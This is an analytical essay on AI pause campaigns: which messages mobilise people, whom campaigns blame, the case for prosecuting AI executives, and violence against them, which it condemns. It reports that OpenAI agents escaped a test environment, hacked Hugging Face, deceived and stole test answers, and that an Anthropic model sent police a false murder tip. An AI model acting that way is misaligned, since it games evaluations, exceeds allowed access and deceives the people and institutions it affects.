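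Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as best and worst equally often scored around zero. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, whose three messages did the most consistently well. Existential risk came last. It was worst or second worst for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

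This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages but poor at showing whether any of them works. One of the eighteen messages would have come first and another last even if all of them would have brought every respondent out to march, or none would have. The ranking also depends on which themes are tested. Environmental harm, which came top in Britain, wasn't among the six American themes, so the two studies' top results don't really conflict.

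In an earlier survey, in June 2025, Seismic polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI well below problems such as war and climate change. According to Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, people thought AI would worsen almost everything they care about. Seismic also looked for groups that were both worried and likely to take civic action. One group, which it calls World Guardians, consists of fairly affluent, socially progressive people who vote, sign petitions and worry more about society than about their own jobs. They probably resemble a pause campaign's natural supporters more than the average respondent does.

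Sources disagree about one Seismic result. According to the LessWrong post, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the same research among polls in which concern has held steady at around 60%. Their account is safer to rely on, so there is little reason to think that extinction warnings have reduced concern.

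The harm that worries people most can also differ from the one they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cites Social Change Lab research in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that it is the most likely subject of protest. But the Lab found that people were most willing to act on environmental harm. This may be because people don't know what they could do about AI-enabled warfare, whereas they can object when a data centre seeks planning permission from the local council.

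Other evidence suggests that people can come to take extinction seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and nobody measured whether they did anything afterwards. But their response is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

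In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious recorded the reactions of focus groups of American conservatives and liberals as they listened to a script about AI (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as evidence that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the danger no longer sounded to them like fearmongering.

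Engagious made other changes to the script between the rounds, including an acknowledgement that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The result is still a problem for the consent argument, which relies on the companies' own warnings. A conservative who doesn't believe Altman's warning has no reason to be angry that Altman ignored it. An organiser would do better to start with something an AI system has already done.

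### Is it the topic or the injustice?

None of these tests shows whether an injustice frame helps. Social Change Lab compared one harm with another. Its plan, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to have separate groups read about harms such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and existential risk. Someone who read about a data centre draining the local water supply may have been angrier than someone who read about extinction, but the water shortage is also nearer, more certain and easier to prevent. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 100 and 14.

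Trippenbach and colleagues varied the wording within each theme, comparing plain statements of risk with appeals to consensus and with storytelling. They concluded that the theme mattered more than the wording. Plain statements of risk worked best in messages about jobs and children. But the researchers didn't compare a message that blames someone with an otherwise identical message that doesn't.

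To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and change only the frame. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) did this in three surveys of 7,867 American adults, but every message concerned bias in AI systems, and the surveys ended in March 2023. Brodeur also kept to a single harm, AI's effect on the environment, and found that negative messages raised support for regulation. Whether the messages came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. That is evidence about opinion, however, and most people in Britain already agree that AI needs more regulation.

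The closest test of injustice framing concerns protest rights, not AI. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,500 British adults either one of five arguments for defending protest rights or an unrelated text. The injustice argument, that the authorities enforce protest law unfairly or disproportionately, made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did. The argument that protest works was the only one to change what people did. It raised by two percentage points the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP.

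This seems to count against injustice frames, but another of the five arguments, which described companies using the courts against protesters, did make people more willing to act. It also improved attitudes to protest rights more than any other argument. Perhaps readers responded because the wrong had a powerful culprit, as Gamson would expect. This is only a guess, since the two texts differed in other ways. Someone could test it for AI quite cheaply by giving one group the plain version of Hubinger's estimate and another the rewritten version, then counting how many people in each group sign a petition.

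All the AI tests also predate Coxon's warning. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK that September, when extinction was all over the news, so a message that comes last in a national survey can evidently still recruit. Those recruits are fewer than one in 500 British adults, and a survey of a few thousand people could easily miss them. The few who respond strongly should matter more than the average response to a campaign that needs a bigger march rather than a majority of votes.

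Coxon's warning also differed from the ones in the surveys. He had quit, and he said that his former colleagues believed in the danger and were continuing anyway, which contains most of the elements of an injustice claim. It's impossible to tell how much of the surge came from this and how much from the volume of news coverage.

### Should campaigns lead with present harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships, and connect these to larger risks later. They point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate issues before they were grouped together as "the environment". Similarly, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. The LessWrong post gives the British example of Molly Russell, a teenager whose father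 campaigned about harmful content on Instagram after her death. His campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the harm that prompted it.

Alex McCoy, who is building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety campaigners will never match the industry's money, so they need allies who have votes and their own reasons to fight. He expects the people AI is hurting now to fight hardest. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms", and thinks the underlying problem is a set of billionaire investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, agrees that campaigners have to "take side roads".

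The commentator Anton Leicht argues that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will end up dropping the issue of extinction, because the demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both.

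Recent events give Leicht some support. When Americans complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills, Anthropic pledged to cover the extra costs, and most of the big technology companies then signed a similar pledge. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots after facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. The British government retreated from a plan to make it easier for AI companies to train on copyrighted work. These are gains for the people concerned, but none required a company to stop developing more capable AI. Social Change Lab, writing for Waging Nonviolence (2025), similarly complained that fights over specific AI harms had stayed scattered and local and hadn't formed a movement about the larger risks.

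Local opposition can still slow AI development. The LessWrong post counts more than 800 community groups fighting data centres in 49 American states, and says local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first three months of 2026. Companies need those buildings to train and run their models, but they can try another county or country. Most of the protesters want the data centre gone from their town, whatever happens to AI.

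The same post contrasts the 300 people at the February march with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and treats the difference as proof that extinction doesn't mobilise people. But marching through London takes most of a Saturday, compared with a minute to sign a petition. It would be fairer to compare marches with other marches, and PauseAI UK's November crowd was about as large as any that present-harm campaigners have brought out in London.

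Campaigners may not have to choose one message for everyone. The post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The script that worked for Engagious covered both, beginning with jobs, data centres and children, then the Hugging Face incident, and finally catastrophe.

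Whether people know what they are joining matters more than the order. Someone who comes to a meeting about her electricity bill and finds that the organisers mainly want a global halt to AI may feel manipulated, as Gamson warned. She may also leave once the company pays the bill. The consent argument gives her a better reason to stay, because the company that built next door without her consent is also risking her life without her consent, and paying her bill does not remove that risk.

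## Who do pause campaigns blame?

Campaigners who use the consent argument have to say who is taking the gamble. Pause campaigners have blamed particular executives, the AI companies, a race that traps those companies, governments that fail to stop the race, and AI itself. In Gamson's account, people get angry with someone who could have decided otherwise, and these culprits differ widely in how much choice they seem to have.

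### From the chief executive to the machine

It is easiest to be angry with a named person. Giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg led the London march of 5 December 2026, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Frankie Murden, who covered the march for Socialist Worker, described the pair as tech billionaires, and the heads seemed to mock their wealth and power rather than any particular decision about AI. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Marchers at a PauseAI protest made a more exact accusation when they chanted "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" and "Dario Amodei, reckless!" about the men who run Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Calling them reckless means that they see a danger and go ahead anyway, not that they want to hurt anyone.

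Other protests accuse whole companies. In July 2026 hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter reported in *Photos* (2026). A company can be blamed for longer than its boss, who may resign, but it is harder to picture or shame. Irreplaceable addresses this by blaming "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives", a group small enough for its audience to picture without knowing their names. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's web page for its October protest, shows people holding signs such as "No CEO Should Decide Our Future".

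Pause campaigns mostly accuse governments of doing nothing. People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, but a government has a duty to protect its citizens, so its failure can still be a wrong. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that American states have a moral duty to act on AI if Congress doesn't. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who included herself in the blame when she asked how many more of the industry's engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe "for us to regulate this industry". Pull The Plug blames both government and Big Tech for promising jobs, growth and a "perfect future" that the group says nobody has seen.

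A campaign that blames AI itself will find it easier to frighten people than to anger them. A model that hacks a website may be dangerous, but shaming it would be pointless. In October 2026, after an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, Senator Bernie Sanders presented the incident as a case of executives escaping the rules that bind everyone else. He pointed out that police would arrest anyone else who did that. International Business Times' *Sanders Calls For Criminal Prosecution of AI CEOs* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "Prosecute CEOs when their products break the law and pause advanced AI NOW."

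### How a race dissolves blame

PauseAI's own explanation of the danger has hardly any villains. Its *Theory of Change* lists "race dynamics" as the first reason there is no pause yet. The best model commands the highest price, and the leading country gains economic and strategic power. People inside the AI companies tend to understand the risks, but they have strong incentives to work on capabilities instead of safety. Politicians often don't know enough about the risks, and might not want to slow down even if they did.

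A simple example shows how this affects blame. Suppose only two companies, Alpha and Beta, are building advanced AI. Both bosses put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both companies continue, 9% if only one does, and 1% if neither does. If Alpha stops alone, it loses its customers and best engineers to Beta, and the risk falls by only one percentage point. Alpha's boss decides that this isn't nearly worth the loss and continues. Beta's boss reasons the same way, so the risk stays at 10%, although both would prefer 1%.

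An organiser who confronts Alpha's boss will be told, truthfully, that stopping alone would have changed almost nothing. Beta's boss can say the same. The obvious remedy is a rule that stops both companies at once, and both bosses might welcome it. The organiser then has no wrongdoers to blame, only two worried people who need a negotiator, and the message has changed from "they are doing this to us" to "we all need to coordinate". That may describe the problem correctly, but it is close to blaming "the system", which in Gamson's view leaves people resigned.

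PauseAI draws the conclusion that the example suggests, that nobody should expect a pause in one place, and wants an international one. It describes the core problem in politics as a lack of information and emotional insight, which puts little blame on politicians. This framing is sensible for volunteers who lobby, since a member of parliament is more likely to meet someone who offers to explain a risk than someone who calls her an accomplice. But it is less likely than blame to draw large crowds to a protest.

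Talk of a race doesn't have to excuse anyone, though. If two men race their cars through a residential street and one of them hits a child, no court would accept the defence that each sped up because the other did, since they are guilty precisely because they raced. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, used the word in this sense when he said that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Campaigners who speak of a "reckless race", as PauseAI UK did outside Downing Street in September 2026, are closer to Coxon's usage than to that of "race dynamics". But the comparison with the drivers is fair only if the companies could have chosen not to race.

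### Could the companies have chosen otherwise?

The people who founded AI companies chose to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls wondering early in his career whether to work in the field at all. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes instead that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. Campaigners can cite this as a clear statement that people are responsible for the risks.

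Amodei defends his choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that staying out would have deprived people of AI's benefits or left the technology to authoritarian powers. He says Anthropic could start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, by building carefully and still making money. He could be right. But a careful company is also one more competitor for the others to fear, so the founders helped create the pressure that the industry now uses as a defence. This criticism applies less to a researcher who joined last year, when the race was already under way.

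Campaigners can also reply that the companies fought the rules that would have freed them from the race. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 pause letter, said that September that decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation had "lulled" governments into inactivity. "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems," he said, according to Fortune (2023). Russell's account moves the blame for government inaction back to the companies. The more recent record is mixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move too slowly, and in his September essay he asks governments to make other leading companies match a safety commitment Anthropic had just made. The charge that "Big Tech lobbies against regulation" is therefore too broad to be reliable, and an organiser would be safer naming one company and the bill it opposed.

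The two-company example suggests a harder test, which is whether a boss supports a rule that binds both companies. A boss who believes the warnings and is racing only because of the competition should be eager for one.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 people who work at the leading AI companies went some way towards asking for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Their statement said that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies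 wanted a neutral body to check that everyone was slowing at the same time.

The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Amodei's September plan goes further than the statement, but he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

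An executive may refuse to back a halt because he thinks it would be a mistake. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is why he keeps building, he has decided that the cures are worth the danger, and the race isn't what stops him from supporting a pause. Campaigners can then object that he had no right to decide this for everyone else.

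### Alinsky's rule

Saul Alinsky, a community organiser from Chicago, had a rule for dealing with opponents who pass the blame around: "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, polarize it" (*Rules for Radicals*, 1971). If rats infest a block of flats, for example, the landlord might blame the city's refuse service, which blames the mayor's budget, while the mayor blames the landlord. Alinsky would have the tenants pick one of them and "freeze" him by refusing to hear that others are guilty too. The target should be a person, because Alinsky thought people can't work up much hostility towards a city hall or a corporation. The tenants should also present him as entirely in the wrong, even if the organiser privately thinks the case is closer, because few people will fight for a cause they consider 52% right.

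This advice seems to suit the AI race, where each company can point to its rivals and the American companies can all point to China. An organiser who follows Alinsky picks Amodei or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a target and ignores arguments about what the others would do.

Alinsky's targets could usually end the dispute by giving in, as a landlord could by calling the exterminator, but Altman can only stop OpenAI. If he resigned, the board would appoint somebody else and the work would continue. This is the problem Gamson warned about with trivial targets. People also don't always direct their anger at the person who made the decision. Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, calls Altman "public enemy number one" of the movement against data centres, though local officials usually decide whether a data centre gets built.

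Presenting an opponent as entirely wrong creates problems for a campaign that relies on experts. The campaign would have to leave out Amodei's support for outside evaluators, and a journalist would soon report it. It might also alienate the people who signed the July statement, some of whom could become witnesses, as Coxon did. After attacks on Altman's home in 2026, organisers also have to consider the safety of anyone they name.

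Alinsky's advice is still useful if the campaign blames its target only for what that person controls. Amodei can't end the race, but he alone decides whether he will publicly back a binding halt. Marchers can press him on that without blaming him for everything his competitors do, and "reckless" suits this narrower charge better than "evil".

### A confession or an alibi?

AI executives have been warning about their own product for years, unlike landlords, who tend to deny that their buildings have rats. In May 2023, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

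The warnings became more urgent in September 2026. In his essay of September 12, Amodei called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Two days later, Altman listed ways AI progress could go very badly, beginning with "we could lose control of the future to AI".

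Irreplaceable treats these statements as confessions. Its walkout page puts them under the heading "In their own words", next to Coxon's accusation and a post by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks AI "might kill everyone". The page then says that the people building AI are "racing ahead anyway, betting that we stay quiet". Quoting the warnings this way means that readers don't have to trust an activist about the danger and the executives can't claim they didn't know about it.

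But a reader who looks up Amodei's essay will find that he seems to be trying to fix the problem. Irreplaceable quotes his sentence about slowing down but omits the next one, which says that progress will still seem fast. Amodei also writes that the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone who finds all this reasonable may conclude that responsible people are already dealing with the problem, and that there's no need to march against Amodei because he agrees with the marchers.

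Others will think the warning is a sales pitch. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei as "a positioning statement". *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, a forum post, argues that ordinary people "smell a rat" because the two men talk about extinction but conspicuously don't say "shut it down". That fits what happened in Engagious's focus groups, where conservatives were unmoved when the script quoted AI executives. For a pause campaign, this is the worst of the three reactions, because people who think the danger is hype have no reason to want a pause, however much they dislike the executives.

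When an AI executive warns that the technology is dangerous and calls for government oversight, the public may credit him with honesty or suspect him of seeking an advantage for his company. People are likely to get angry only if someone asks why the company is still building the technology. To turn his warning into an accusation, campaigners have to set it beside the work he is continuing and the halt he won't support.

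Insiders who quit may be more useful to pause campaigns than executives who stay. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, explaining the September surge to Foot, credited Coxon's announcement of what AI researchers believe. "Suddenly the message clicks," he said. Coxon had given up his job, so nobody could easily accuse him of advertising.

### What tobacco and oil companies hid

The best-known campaigns against whole industries had a lie to expose. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Internal documents then showed that people in the industry had concluded the opposite decades earlier. By the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists were accurately forecasting global warming, but the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on the science. Climate campaigners used the slogan "Exxon Knew".

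The lies made it easier to provoke anger. People don't usually hide what they think is innocent, so the secrecy looked like proof of guilt. The leaked documents gave campaigners a dramatic moment of discovery, and the deception explained why the victims hadn't protected themselves. "Anthropic Knew" would not work as a slogan, because Anthropic's chief executive has written about the dangers of AI on his own website.

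But being open about the risks excuses an AI executive less than it would have excused a tobacco executive. Once cigarette packets carried health warnings, tobacco companies could argue in court that smokers had known the risk and chosen to smoke. A reader horrified by Amodei's essay can stop using chatbots, but if AI causes a catastrophe, she will suffer it along with the heaviest users.

The AI industry's openness about the danger does affect how much blame falls on governments. Tobacco and oil companies delayed regulation partly by confusing policymakers. Ministers who ignore AI can't say that the industry hid the danger, which strengthens a campaign's case for blaming them.

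AI companies may still have smaller things to hide. Amodei's September essay concedes that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out that sentence, because a long report can still be incomplete. A leaked memo about an incident that a company had covered up could help a pause campaign as the tobacco papers helped the campaign against smoking. The false tip in Philadelphia isn't quite a cover-up, because most of the delay came from Anthropic failing to notice it. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

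### The case for prosecution

A few days after Amodei's essay appeared, Juliette Kayyem (2026), a former American homeland security official, argued in The Atlantic that executives who know their work could kill people may be committing a crime. She titled the accompanying newsletter "They are titans. They may also be criminals." She named Altman, Musk and Amodei, and wrote that the tools already exist to "criminally punish those who threaten our right to stay alive".

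A criminal charge would solve the problem of the race, because a court tries a particular person for what that person did. Just Security explains that most ordinary American criminal statutes require prosecutors to show that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Prosecutors could use the executives' public warnings against them as evidence of awareness, but an executive who warns that AI in general might kill people does not necessarily know that a particular test will send agents into another company's computers.

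The law may also be less ready than Kayyem suggests. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a LessWrong post by someone who isn't a lawyer, notes that laws against reckless endangerment and public nuisance exist, but that the bar for bringing such a case in the United States seems quite high. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* examines the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents stole the answers to a test they were taking. Instead of suing, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. The article concludes that no existing offence squarely fits what the agents did, and proposes a new offence for companies.

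The economist Dean Baker wants prosecutors to set aside the risk of extinction. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (Baker, 2026), he imagines AI systems that hack a city's traffic controls or falsify the results of a drug trial, and argues that state prosecutors could charge the people responsible under existing laws. His argument doesn't depend on agreement about extinction, but it is less useful to a pause campaign, because a company could pay the fine, improve its security and go on to train a larger model.

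Prosecutors who relied on executives' warnings would also give every executive a reason to stop issuing them, and company lawyers would quickly make sure they stopped. The AI industry might then begin to keep the kind of secrets that made tobacco companies easy to hate, and the public would know less about the danger.

### Do the campaigns share an enemy?

Executives appeal to organisers as a target partly because people with very different worries can all blame them. The technology writer Jasmine Sun calls the resulting outlook "AI populism", which she defines as seeing AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing on an unwilling public.

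Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks the term is misleading. Under Sun's definition, a neighbour who speaks against a data centre at a zoning meeting belongs to the same movement as the man accused of firebombing Altman's house. Karpf sees two groups with "practically nothing in common" except that both cause problems for the AI industry. In his account, opponents of data centres distrust corporate power and use ordinary democratic procedures to demand cleaner air, lower bills and more openness, while people who fear extinction have a different culture and different reasons. He adds that grouping them together helps Altman, who can then use one violent man to discredit all his critics.

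By October 2026 the two groups had more in common than Karpf acknowledged, and they had come to blame the same people. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's walkout page include National Nurses United and the environmental group Food & Water Watch, but also Stop the AI Race and Evitable. Evitable is a nonprofit whose founder, the AI researcher David Krueger, warns about AI systems that build their own successors. Irreplaceable's signs against "AI oligarchs" fit Sun's definition almost word for word, whereas PauseAI's phrase "race dynamics" doesn't fit it at all.

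Karpf's distinction still matters after the crowd has gathered, because a contract protecting nurses' jobs would not reduce the danger that worries Krueger.

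## Does blaming named people lead to violence?

An organiser who directs a crowd's anger at a named executive may also give a violent person someone to attack. This worry became much more concrete in April 2026, when police arrested a man who had allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman. He had posted in the online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI.

### The attack on Altman's home

The FBI agent Villalobos set out the allegations in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Early on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, but nobody reported an injury. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters where, according to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices and a three-part document.

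According to the complaint, the first part of the document said that Moreno-Gama had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to run or invest in AI companies. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that the document asked others to join Moreno-Gama's movement.

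Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and, Courthouse News reported, eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May. His lawyer had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The allegations were still unproven that month, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was due on 19 August.

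Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a possible gunshot near Altman's home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, counted this as a second attack but said it was unclear whether the suspects had targeted Altman. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with him, so it shouldn't count as evidence that anger at AI executives is turning violent.

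### What the groups knew

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI says he held no role and attended no events. It banned him after the attack. When it realised that investigators might need his messages, it stopped a moderator from deleting them.

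*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one of the messages, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer recruiting for a march could have written the same sentence, so it's hard to see how a moderator could have recognised it as a threat.

The suspect gave a clearer sign on Stop AI's forum, where, according to the group, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant nobody there learned what he was thinking.

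PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026).

In November 2025, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told police it feared he might harm people who develop AI. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company told staff there to shelter in place. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

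Kirchner had been much closer to the movement than Moreno-Gama, who was known to it only through a public server. His closeness made him harder to disown, but it also meant that people who knew him noticed the change in him and warned the police.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to real incidents. Its article, republished by The Currency as *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, describes a man who got into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home. He told a guard that an Anthropic executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence. Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour over time to catch signs of escalation. The American Prospect reports that the company now routinely reports threats to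 police departments around the country.

### How a warning could become a motive

The argument against combining extreme warnings with named culprits is that a listener could conclude that violence is justified without anybody telling him so. If AI is about to kill everyone, almost anything that prevented it might seem justified, and if a few known people are responsible, attacking them might seem like a way to prevent it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if it contains no call for violence.

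The second step is wrong about AI. If an executive died, his board would appoint a successor and his competitors would carry on. Governments would probably become less willing to listen to the movement. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, said, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, adds that violence would be immoral even if it worked. Campaigners need to say both, because someone who hears only that violence is ineffective may convince himself that his case is an exception.

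Organisers who follow Alinsky and present one man as entirely to blame hide how little an attack on him would achieve. PauseAI's talk of "race dynamics" at least gives a violent person nobody to attack. Blaming an executive only for the decisions he controls is fairer than Alinsky's approach and probably safer.

A second reply is that the warning may be true, which would justify giving it, though not in every way. Suppose a newspaper discovers that a factory owner is poisoning a town's water. The story might enrage a reader enough to attack him, but most people would still want the newspaper to publish it, since the town needs to stop drinking the water. They would be much less forgiving if the newspaper called him a child killer and printed his home address.

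AI executives give the same warnings, so if campaigners stopped mentioning extinction, a frightened person could still read about it on the companies' websites. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, rejected the idea that the AI safety community was to blame. But he told the Washington Post, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He said preventing radicalisation therefore has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

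PauseAI goes further and argues that its existence makes violence less likely. Without organised, peaceful movements, it says, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Moreno-Gama came across both groups and neither diverted him from violence, while Kirchner had helped start one of them. But someone who gave up a violent plan after joining a march would never appear in the news. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare people who joined such groups with similarly angry people who didn't, and there are too few attackers for the comparison to reveal much.

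### What research can show about rhetoric

Attacks are so rare that even a serious effect of rhetoric on violence would be very hard to detect. Suppose that ten million people hear about AI risk and that, without harsh language, an average of one of them would attack someone each year. If harsh language doubled the risk, the average would rise to two. But a researcher who counted two attacks in a year couldn't conclude much, because two or more would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if the average were still one.

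Researchers can measure whether rhetoric changes attitudes more easily than whether it causes violence. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe gave people political messages that were identical except that some used mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause. These metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This suggests speakers should consider the most volatile people in the audience as well as the average listener. But hardly anyone who expresses support for violence in a survey goes on to commit it.

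The Post also reported that Robert Pape, who studies political violence at the University of Chicago, had tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence in support of their beliefs. Surveys can exaggerate that support. Sean Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people for *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) and found that vague questions and careless answers had inflated earlier estimates of support for partisan violence. The median earlier estimate was 18.5%, compared with 2.9% in their studies. Even 2.9% of American adults would be several million people, nearly all of whom never attack anybody.

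Inferring the effect of rhetoric from a single attacker is no more reliable. Mowshowitz notes that nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric influenced the suspect and how far he sought out the server because of what he already believed. He had other influences too. The Week's *AI* reports that he had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. If his lawyer is right that he was psychotic, that would be another cause, but rhetoric could still have contributed, because an illness can make someone dangerous while the ideas around him influence whom he fears.

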